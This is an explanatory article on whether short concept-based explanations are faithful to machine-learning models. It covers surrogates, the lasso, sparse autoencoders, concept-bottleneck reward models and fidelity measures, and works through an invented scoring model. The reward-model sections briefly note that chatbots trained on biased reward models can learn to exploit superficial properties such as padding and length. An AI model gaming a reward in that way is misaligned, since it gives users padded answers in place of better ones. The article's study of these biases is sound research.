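# Faithfulness of short concept-based explanations of model behaviour

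## What a short list of concepts claims about a model

A concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of a machine-learning model in terms of properties that people can name and recognise, such as "cites a source" or "shows a wheel". People ask for such explanations because a neural network computes its output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, none of which has a readable label. A short list names a few concepts, sometimes with weights, as what drives the model's behaviour. Checking that the list is true of the model is harder than checking that it reads well, partly because the same list can mean several things.

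*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) looked for the parts of a photograph that matter when Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, predicts each category. For police vans, the important concepts included the tyre and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball photographs they checked in the training data.

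Other models compare things instead of sorting them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three large language models each pick the better response in more than 27,000 pairs, then searched for concepts associated with the chosen responses. All three models tended to pick responses that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, whereas human annotators tended to do the opposite. Saying that a model "prefers" such responses means that its output favours them and doesn't imply that the model has wishes.

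Researchers draw up the same kind of list for human choices, which developers use to train many models. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied votes on LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbot answers. After controlling for length, they found that headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusals to answer with a win rate 31 points lower. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, supports the use of short lists by reporting that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in people's preferences across six datasets.

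### Concepts, reward models and surrogates

"Concept" has no settled definition. Ghorbani and colleagues don't define it, but they ask that different people attach similar meanings to a concept, and that its examples resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) more formally defines a concept as a variable with a limited number of values, each of which corresponds to a distinct attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. A yes-or-no concept has the values 1 and 0. Some concepts can be measured by counting, as when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts exclamation marks. Others, like "shows empathy", need a person or another model to judge whether a response has them.

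A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons so that it can score responses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same query, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that A wins. If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If A scores 2 points more than B, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the odds. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores, so if the reward model overrates some superficial property, the chatbot can learn the same fault.

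A surrogate is a simple model, often a linear one on a few concepts, fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex model. It makes a list of concepts testable, because we can feed it the concepts of a new input and compare its output with the complex model's. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the output. A list that works only with a complicated surrogate does little to help the reader understand the model.

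Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a model rejected a particular response. A global explanation covers a whole category of inputs or the whole model. Surrogates can be local too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes LIME as approximating a model with a simple one near a single input. The distinction matters when someone applies a list outside its scope. "Jerseys" may be a good global answer for basketball photographs, but it doesn't explain the network's output on a photograph with no jersey in it.

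### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation's claims about a model are true. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge acts on a false belief about why the model made the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

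An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's output. The system highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it.

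Ratings could mislead in the basketball case, because most readers would find a list with "ball" at the top more plausible than one with "jerseys" at the top, even though the "jerseys" list would be more faithful. Similarly, when Kumar and Ahuja compared methods that extract concepts from image models, they found that many of the visually compelling explanations were not faithful by their measure. Ratings are still useful for a list that people are supposed to use. Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers to rate 47 concepts that predicted human choices, and the researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. The evidence that the concepts track the choices came from a separate statistical analysis.

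A short list of concepts can't be expected to be perfectly faithful to a model. Every explanation simplifies, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and critics who look for those inputs will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to say for which models, tasks or regions of the input space an explanation is faithful enough to use. This doesn't settle what the explanation has to be true about.

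### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence "the model prefers cited sources" can mean three things. It can mean that citations predict the model's choices, so that responses with citations win more often than those without. It can mean that the choices depend on citations, so that adding a citation to a response and changing nothing else changes what the model picks. Or it can mean that citations suffice, so that the model favours a response that has them whatever else it contains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make a related point about explanations that pick out a few features of an input. The form of such an explanation does not settle whether the output depends on those features or whether they are enough to support it, and formal criteria of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in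 opposite orders.

Testing the predictive claim requires only a record of choices and some statistics. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions to estimate how citations relate to the choices of human researchers and four language models, controlling as far as possible for the answers' length and content. For Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge responses, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the variety of sources was associated with a 7.0-point higher chance of winning. The same advantage in the number of citations was associated with a 12.8-point lower chance. So even on the weakest reading, whether "prefers cited sources" is true of this model depends on whether the concept refers to the variety of sources or the number of citations.

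The pattern also shifts with the data. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots with web search, found that users favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations went with their votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). *SciArena* (2025), the platform from which the 12,249 pairs come, reports a much weaker link between votes and the number of citations, and a clear preference for citations that fit the text. Both papers report human votes, but the same limit applies to a model judge. A predictive claim that holds for the judge on one population of responses may fail on another.

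Hou and colleagues state that their estimates are correlations, not causes, and Movva and colleagues give the same warning about their lists. Causes are hard to identify because concepts often occur together. Long answers tend to have more citations, headings and detail, and it may not be possible to tell from a record of choices which of these the model responds to.

To test dependence, someone has to intervene by changing one concept in the input (or in the model's internal state) while holding the rest fixed, and see how the output changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues do this with pairs of responses that differ mainly in one property, such as the same answer with and without padding. On average, their models favoured the padded version in 60.1% of cases. This average does not establish a general rule about reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a length-related bias in every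 reward model it covers, but the direction differs. Some models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers now favour short wrong answers over correct ones.

Hou and colleagues ran a smaller set of interventions on citations, using 169 pairs. They left the text of a response alone and damaged its reference list. Wrong past years, impossible future years and scrambled titles each made all four models less likely to favour the response, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between references reduced this likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the models. Oddly, random wrong years had a larger effect than future years. These results show that the models' choices depend on what is in the reference list. But none of the edits adds or removes a citation, so they do not test the claim that adding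 one changes the model's choice.

Testing sufficiency requires another experiment, which keeps the concept, removes or varies everything else, and checks whether the output stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted fragments showing the four most important concepts of a category at random places on a blank image. The network still named the right category more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 categories, and more than 40% of the time for more than half of them. An accuracy of 40% is far above chance but much too low to show that the concepts alone determine the output. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make sufficiency part of the explanation by calculating the probability that setting a concept suffices for the output.

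Dependence and sufficiency can each hold without the other, so each claim needs its own test. Suppose a model accepts any response that has a citation or runs to more than 500 words. A citation is always sufficient, but adding one to a 600-word response changes nothing. If the model instead accepts only responses with both properties, removing the citation from an accepted response always leads to rejection, but a citation alone is never sufficient.

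Consumer credit is a useful place to look for such tests. US law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues explain that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The resulting list is short and consequential, and its reader has no access to the model. FinRegLab, an outside research organisation, has tested the software that generates such lists. An applicant's file is also easier to experiment on than an essay, because a tester can change one entry and run the model again, whereas it is hard to add a citation to a response without also making it longer.

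### An invented model

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, makes the differences concrete. It gives each response a score

s = 2L − 3WT

and accepts the response when s is at least 1. Each letter stands for a concept and equals 1 if the concept is true of the response and 0 if it is not. L means that the response is long, W that its writer used non-standard English, and T that it is on a medical topic. The product WT equals 1 only when W and T are both true. A fourth concept, C, means that the response cites a source. C does not appear in the formula and has no effect on the score.

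| Response | Score | Decision | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, W and T not both true | 2 | accept | 49.5% |
| Long, W and T both true | −1 | reject | 0.5% |
| Short, W and T not both true | 0 | reject | 49.5% |
| Short, W and T both true | −3 | reject | 0.5% |

The shares follow from how often the concepts occur. L and C are each true in half of cases and agree in 90% of them, so 45% of responses are long and cite a source, 45% are short and cite none, 5% are long and cite none, and 5% are short and cite a source. W and T are each true in 10% of cases, independently of each other and of L and C, so both are true in 1% of cases.

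In this population the model accepts about 89% of the responses that cite a source and about 10% of those that don't, so "the model prefers cited sources" is true as a predictive claim. It is false as a claim about dependence, because adding a citation never changes the score. It is also false as a claim about sufficiency, because a short response with a citation scores 0 at best and the model rejects it. "The model prefers long responses" is much more accurate. Length predicts the decision, lengthening a short response turns a rejection into an acceptance, and length alone is enough for acceptance, except in the 1% of cases where the response is in non-standard English and on a medical topic.

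## How the short list is made

Researchers usually make a short list by collecting candidate concepts, labelling every input for each candidate, fitting a surrogate that predicts the model's output from the labels, and keeping the few concepts that contribute most to the prediction. Mistakes at an early step are hard to notice later. Suppose the candidate list for the invented model omits length and contains only citations. Citations have no true effect on the model's output, but a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum, gives them a weight of about 4.3. The surrogate therefore multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 74 when a response cites a source.

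### Where the candidates come from

People can write the candidate concepts themselves. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten for judging chatbot responses: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Such a list is easy to read, but it can only reveal influences someone thought of beforehand.

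A language model can also propose candidates. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives principles from preference data in this way and has AI annotators test them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give a language model pairs of options and ask it for reasons to choose each one. The model then groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. One dimension for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private".

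Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between the options' embeddings lies along these dimensions. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The dimensions covered roughly 14–17% of the variation for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. Fifteen directions chosen purely to capture variation would have covered about seven times as much of the variation between responses. A list of sensible reasons can therefore leave most of the differences between responses undescribed. Much of the uncovered variation may have nothing to do with anyone's preferences, though, so the 6% doesn't measure how many relevant concepts are missing.

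The short list can omit a relevant concept. When Movva and colleagues applied *Inverse Constitutional AI* to the LMArena votes, none of the resulting principles captured the visitors' preference for headings and lists or their preference for unsafe answers. Their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, had found both preferences.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of another network as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns a list of numbers h into feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

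z = f(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets most feature values to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Since the autoencoder must rebuild each input from only a few features, the features tend to correspond to patterns that recur in the data. To study preferences, researchers often let h be the difference between the embeddings of two responses, so that each feature represents a way responses differ.

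*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that later work has adapted. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, select the features that predict the outcome, and have a language model name them, since features come without names. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains that the language model sees texts that activate a feature strongly next to texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the contrast. The procedure is attractive because nobody has to guess the concepts in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that sparse autoencoders are best used to discover unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

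Which features an autoencoder finds depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less instability when they trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared mostly tracked surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Stability also varies with how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports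 that about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, about 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with a limit of 256.

It isn't clear how far these figures apply to preference data, for which researchers often use an autoencoder with just 32 features. Movva and colleagues trained two such autoencoders on the same dataset and found that features in one generally had close counterparts in the other. They matched features by the similarity of their descriptions, which is a looser test than comparing the features directly.

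### Labelling the inputs

With a sparse autoencoder, the feature values serve as the labels. If a concept starts as a phrase, a person or a model has to decide which inputs have it. Laguna and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o to compare responses on each of their ten concepts. Their "honesty" labels therefore reflect how GPT-4o applies the word, which may differ from what the reader of the list means by it.

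Wrong labels in the training data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) corrupts labels in sets of photographs, then trains models that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the category. In CUB, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 16.6% when 10% of labels were wrong and by 51% when 30% were wrong. In AwA2, a set of animal photographs, it fell by only 9.4% when 30% were wrong. Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much harm as corrupting both the concept and category labels.

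Real labelling errors are also less random than this. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who records a bird's red wings as brown because of the lighting. An error like that replaces one concept in the record with a related one, and the explanation can then attribute the model's behaviour to the replacement.

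Even random labelling errors can shift credit between concepts. In the invented model, suppose the citation labels are all correct but a random 10% of the length labels are wrong. A response's true length then agrees with its length label in 90% of cases, and it also agrees with the presence of a citation in 90% of cases. The two labels predict the model's decision equally well, so a regression on both gives them the same weight. If 20% of the length labels are wrong, "cites a source" becomes the better predictor and enters the list first.

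### The surrogate and the lasso

Suppose there are n inputs and m candidate concepts. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model accepts input i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢⱼ be the label of input i for concept j. The surrogate's probability of acceptance is

pᵢ = σ(b₀ + b₁cᵢ₁ + … + bₘcᵢₘ),

where σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula. The lasso is a way of fitting the weights that also shortens the list. It minimises

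−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

The sum over inputs measures how badly the probabilities fit the model's decisions. The sum over concepts is a penalty on the size of the weights, and the analyst sets its strength, λ. Even a tiny weight costs λ per unit, so a concept gets a weight only if it improves the fit by more than that. More exactly, bⱼ stays at zero as long as

|(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ)| ≤ λ,

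which means that the concept has too little connection with the errors that the rest of the surrogate makes. A larger λ gives a shorter list.

For the invented model, we can work out which concepts the lasso lists, given correct labels, a very large sample and four candidates: length, citations, non-standard English and medical topic. The list is empty when λ is above 0.2475 and contains only length when λ is between 0.0045 and 0.2475. Citations stay out because length accounts for the same decisions better. Non-standard English and medical topic enter only when λ falls below 0.0045, because they affect the score only in combination, and only 1% of responses have both. So the lasso correctly leaves out citations, which have no effect, but unless λ is below 0.0045 it also leaves out two concepts that decide the outcome for a small group of responses.

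When the model compares two responses, A and B, the surrogate works with the differences between their labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σⱼ bⱼ[cⱼ(A) − cⱼ(B)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of concepts in place of each score, and the lasso penalty applies to the weights as before. Anything the two responses have in common cancels out. If every response in a dataset cites a source, the data can't yield a weight for citations, however large the dataset is.

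Analysts often add a constant to the formula to absorb position bias, because some judges favour a response for its position rather than its concepts. Wedgwood and colleagues put the two responses in random order and still found that claude-sonnet-4.5 picked the second one in 61.2% of pairs.

### Choosing between correlated concepts

In the example with correct labels, length predicts strictly better than citations, so there is a good reason for the lasso to keep length and leave out citations. When two correlated concepts predict about equally well, chance variation in the sample determines which one is listed. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, describe this as a known weakness of the method and propose a penalty that varies between predictors to reduce it.

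Statisticians check whether a selection is stable by repeating it on many random resamples of the data. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) does this with medical data. The lasso first selected four genes, but in the resamples it repeatedly selected genes outside those four. One of these had a correlation of 0.978 with one of the original four, so either could replace the other. One gene's estimated effect was much more stable than the others', which suggests that an unstable list can still contain a reliable finding. The lasso handles correlations the same way whether the columns represent genes or concepts, and candidate concepts like "truthfulness" and "honesty" are likely to be close substitutes too.

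One remedy is to keep only the features that the lasso selects consistently across resamples of the data. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) does this with stability selection, requiring a feature to appear in at least 70% of the resamples. But this test can reject relevant features when they are correlated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) recounts a result by Faletto and Bien about a linear model with two highly correlated, equally relevant variables and a third that is less relevant. As the dataset grows, the lasso selects each of the first two in about half of the resamples and the third in nearly all of them. A 70% threshold would therefore keep only the least relevant variable.

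*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) calls this "vote splitting". Grouping near-duplicates reduces it, though the paper warns that the stability figures can still be wrong if the grouping is wrong. For a list of concepts, grouping would mean reporting "length, or something that goes with it" instead of naming one member of the group. This is less satisfying to read, but the data often don't support anything more specific.

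### Five ways to list a judge's preferences

Wedgwood and colleagues show how much the result depends on where the candidates come from. They compared five methods on the choices of gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview, with each method producing 32 features. Some use principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most and does not require that only a few be active at once.

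Three methods work on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. "Differential PCA" applies PCA to this difference, and "differential SAE" applies a sparse autoencoder with 32 features. "SAE + lasso" trains an autoencoder with 128 features and uses the lasso to keep the 32 that best predict the judge's choices. The two "supervised" methods first train a neural network to predict the judge's choices from the prompt and the responses, then apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to the network's second-to-last layer.

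To name a feature, Wedgwood and colleagues gave gpt-5.1 the five pairs with the most extreme values. They then used gpt-5-mini to label which response had the named property more strongly in 100 other pairs with large values. A name passed if these labels matched the feature's values better than chance could explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Predictiveness is the AUC of a logistic regression on the 32 features. The AUC is the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which the judge picked the first response than to one in which it picked the second, so guessing gives 0.5.

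| Method | Names that passed, out of 32 | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, claude-sonnet-4.5 | AUC, gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Differential SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE + lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Nobody could name most of the features that predict the judges' choices well. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the supervised methods' advantage to a non-linear relation between the embeddings and the judges' choices. Part of the advantage may also come from the prompt, which the supervised network was also given and the difference-based methods were not. Using the lasso to pick predictive features raised the AUC by at most 0.02 and left fewer features with a usable name.

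The two scores also cover different lists. The AUC is computed from all 32 features, including those whose names failed, but a reader sees only the names that passed. For the differential SAE, the AUC of 0.61 for gpt-5.1 was therefore computed from 18 named concepts plus 14 features without an acceptable name.

A name can also pass the test while describing its feature only loosely, because it only has to match better than chance, and the test pairs have large feature values, where a name is most likely to fit. On random pairs where the feature was active, Movva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.33 between a feature's values and the labels that a language model assigned from its name. The labels had only three possible values, so even a perfect name would have had a correlation below 1. But 0.33 is low enough that a feature may respond to much that its name doesn't mention.

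A sensible-sounding name doesn't show that a network has learned the concept it describes. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Heap and others, in which automatic naming produced plausible descriptions for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

### Models that score through concepts

Instead of fitting a list to a finished model, developers can build a model that has to score through concepts. A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts from the input, and then predicts the output from the concepts alone. Laguna and colleagues apply this to reward models. In their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, the score of response y to prompt x is

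r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y),

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the model's estimates of the ten concepts and w₁ to w₁₀ are weights that a second network computes from the prompt.

In this design, the ten terms add up exactly to the score, so nothing can affect the score except through a concept estimate or a weight. A surrogate can't guarantee this. But the weights change with the prompt. For example, truthfulness might count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. A single list for all prompts would have to average over such differences, which would make it an approximation, as a surrogate is.

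The design also does not guarantee that each estimate measures the concept it is named after. Labelling every pair for ten concepts is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which labels to collect. Collecting the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty improved the accuracy of the concept estimates faster than collecting labels at random, but the models predicted the preferred response about equally well under every strategy. A bottleneck model can evidently predict the preferred response about as often with worse concept estimates, so its accuracy on that task is weak evidence that its "honesty" estimate measures honesty.

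SARM, the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model, is trained without concept labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then discard the later layers and compute the score as a weighted sum of the feature values, r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ. During training on preference data, they hold the encoder fixed and adjust the weights and the earlier layers of the language model. Because those layers feed the encoder, what a feature responds to can still change. After this training, Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o to name the features from texts that activate them.

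Because the score is a sum, changing a feature's weight changes the score by a known amount, and only for responses that activate that feature. But the feature's name may not describe those responses. GPT-4o labelled feature 60427 "Ethical considerations", and the feature has a positive weight, but one of the texts that activate it is a polite closing line that invites the user to "feel free to ask" further questions. Such a line would raise the score, and the explanation would give ethics as the reason. Similarly, the texts that activate "Derogatory and offensive", which has a negative weight, include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

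The list can also be too long. SARM's feature indices go above 60,000, and up to 3 in every 1,024 features can be active for one response, so more than 170 features can contribute to a single score. Making a short list still requires choosing among them.

SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with more parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. That was still higher than two open reward models in their comparison, so a model can score well without features that mean anything to a person.

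Some models use features from a sparse autoencoder but don't compute the score as a simple sum of them. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) pick 256 features by how much their frequency of activation differs between preferred and rejected responses. They measure how strongly a response points in each feature's direction, then pass the 256 results through a small neural network to get the score. A person could name the features, but the network has no single weight for each one.

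An exact sum with accurate concept labels can still conceal an influence. Suppose a bottleneck version of the invented model has a single concept, called "long", and its score is twice that concept's value. The model computes this value, and training might make it equal L − 1.5WT instead of L. The score is then 2L − 3WT, exactly as before, but length is the only concept in the explanation. If values above 0.5 count as "long", the concept is right for 99.5% of responses. The errors are all on long responses in non-standard English about medical topics.

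## How well the list predicts the model

If a short list sums up a model's behaviour, it should help us predict what the model does with new inputs. One measure of this is fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the complex model's on data not used to fit the surrogate.

A surrogate must be tested on new data because it also fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Suppose we label 100 inputs at random for 32 meaningless concepts, then fit a linear surrogate that predicts a model's scores from those labels. On average, the surrogate will account for about 32% of the variance in those 100 scores. On new inputs, it will usually do worse than predicting the average score every time.

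### Three measures of fidelity

The agreement rate is the share of held-out inputs on which the surrogate and the model make the same decision. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how close each decision was. For models that give scores, researchers often use R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)².

Here sᵢ is the model's score for input i, ŝᵢ is the surrogate's, and s̄ is the average of the model's scores. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses R² for surrogates that cover the neighbourhood of one input, notes that R² is negative when a surrogate does worse than a constant prediction.

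The third measure compares the list with a dense model, which can use all the information in the input instead of a few concepts. With the AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable signal that the list recovers is

(AUC of the list − 0.5) / (AUC of the dense model − 0.5).

Comparing a concept list with the best possible predictor is useful when even that predictor would make many mistakes. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimated a similar ceiling for a network that recognises scenes in photographs. They kept the network's internal features and retrained only its last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions on two other collections of photographs, Pascal and ADE20k. The retrained version matched only 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. A concept list that agrees with the network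 on 60% of the Pascal photographs may therefore be close to the best result possible on that collection.

The choice of measure also affects which concepts are listed. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, fitted some surrogates to the network's full set of outputs and others only to its top prediction. For "bedroom", the concepts with the largest weights were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow when the surrogate was fitted to the full outputs, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it was fitted to the top prediction. *UFO* compared six versions of the method, which also differed in how they encoded the concepts. Two versions typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts for a scene.

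### A high score for an unused concept

The invented model's score is s = 2L − 3WT. Since length is independent of the other two concepts, the variances of the two terms add. The variance of 2L is 1 and that of 3WT is 9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0891, for a total of 1.0891. A linear surrogate that uses only length reproduces just the first term, so its R² is 1/1.0891, or 0.92.

Now suppose length is missing from the candidates. Length and citations agree in 90% of responses, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. A surrogate that uses only citations therefore explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance of the first term, and its R² is 0.64/1.0891, or 0.59.

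| Concepts in the surrogate | R² for the score | Agreement on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predicts the average) | 0 | 50.5% |
| C | 0.59 | 89.6% |
| L | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| L, W and T, each with its own weight | 0.93 | 99.5% |
| L and the product WT | 1 | 100% |

The model ignores citations, even though agreement of almost 90% seems to support "the model prefers cited sources". High fidelity therefore doesn't establish that a model relies on the concepts in the list. Requiring a higher score wouldn't solve the problem, because if length and citations agreed in 99% of responses, citations alone would give an R² of 0.88.

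The mistake becomes visible when the correlation between citations and length changes. The citation surrogate is ŝ = 0.17 + 1.6C. Suppose writers hear that citations raise the model's score and start adding them regardless of length, until half of the long responses and half of the short ones have them. The same surrogate now has an R² of −0.59 and matches only 50% of the model's decisions, although the model hasn't changed. A fidelity score describes a surrogate on a particular population of inputs, and people who act on the list can change that population.

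*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap when an open language model is used as a surrogate for a closed one. The two models' predictions can match even when their attributions, which measure how much each part of the input matters to the output, do not. *Learning to Explain* (2025) likewise gives its explanations of language models that classify text two separate scores, one for how well they predict the model's classifications and one for how well they reflect the way the model arrives at them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, by contrast, takes high fidelity as a sign that an explanation is a trustworthy account of the model's local behaviour. That would be right about the length surrogate but wrong about the citation surrogate, and someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two cases apart.

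A list of separate terms also misses the effects of combinations, as the table's last two rows show. Non-standard English and medical topic raise R² by only 0.01 as separate terms because they matter only in combination. Real models have such combinations too. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares several surrogates for a neural network that grades essays. Small weighted sums of features reached a moderate R². A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent combinations, reached 0.81 to 0.95. But a reader can't work through a random forest mentally, and this one still left 5–19% of the variance in the network's grades unexplained.

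### What to compare a score with

A fidelity score means little without a baseline. If a model rejects 95% of applications, a surrogate that always predicts rejection matches it 95% of the time. R² and AUC account for this, since a constant prediction gets an R² of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

Random lists are a more demanding baseline. Because concepts are correlated, even one chosen at random may partly predict the model's behaviour. In the invented model, a list of one concept drawn at random from the four candidates has an average R² of 0.38. If a method's list scores about the same as random lists of the same length, its score gives no evidence that the method picked its concepts well.

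Randomising the importance of each concept in an explanation tests whether a measure of faithfulness takes importance into account. Kumar and Ahuja did this to a perfect explanation of an image model. Two existing measures gave the randomised explanation the same score as the perfect one, because their surrogates never used the importances. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, which does use them, gave it a worse score. Readers who get a list with importances will rely on them, so a measure that ignores them can't show that the whole list is faithful.

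The list also needs to be compared with simple predictors such as length. Length predicts choices in many preference datasets and correlates with many other concepts, so a list of ten concepts can score well just because its concepts correlate with length. If a word count predicts the model's choices equally well, the list adds nothing to the prediction, although the model may still be responding to one of the listed concepts.

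### Predicting people's choices

*What's In My Human Feedback?* is a large study of how well a few concepts can predict choices between responses. Movva and colleagues used seven datasets, and people made the choices in most of them. The datasets include LMArena votes, conversations about values from PRISM and Community Alignment, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those choices and the embeddings probably don't capture it. The results therefore apply to more subjective questions.

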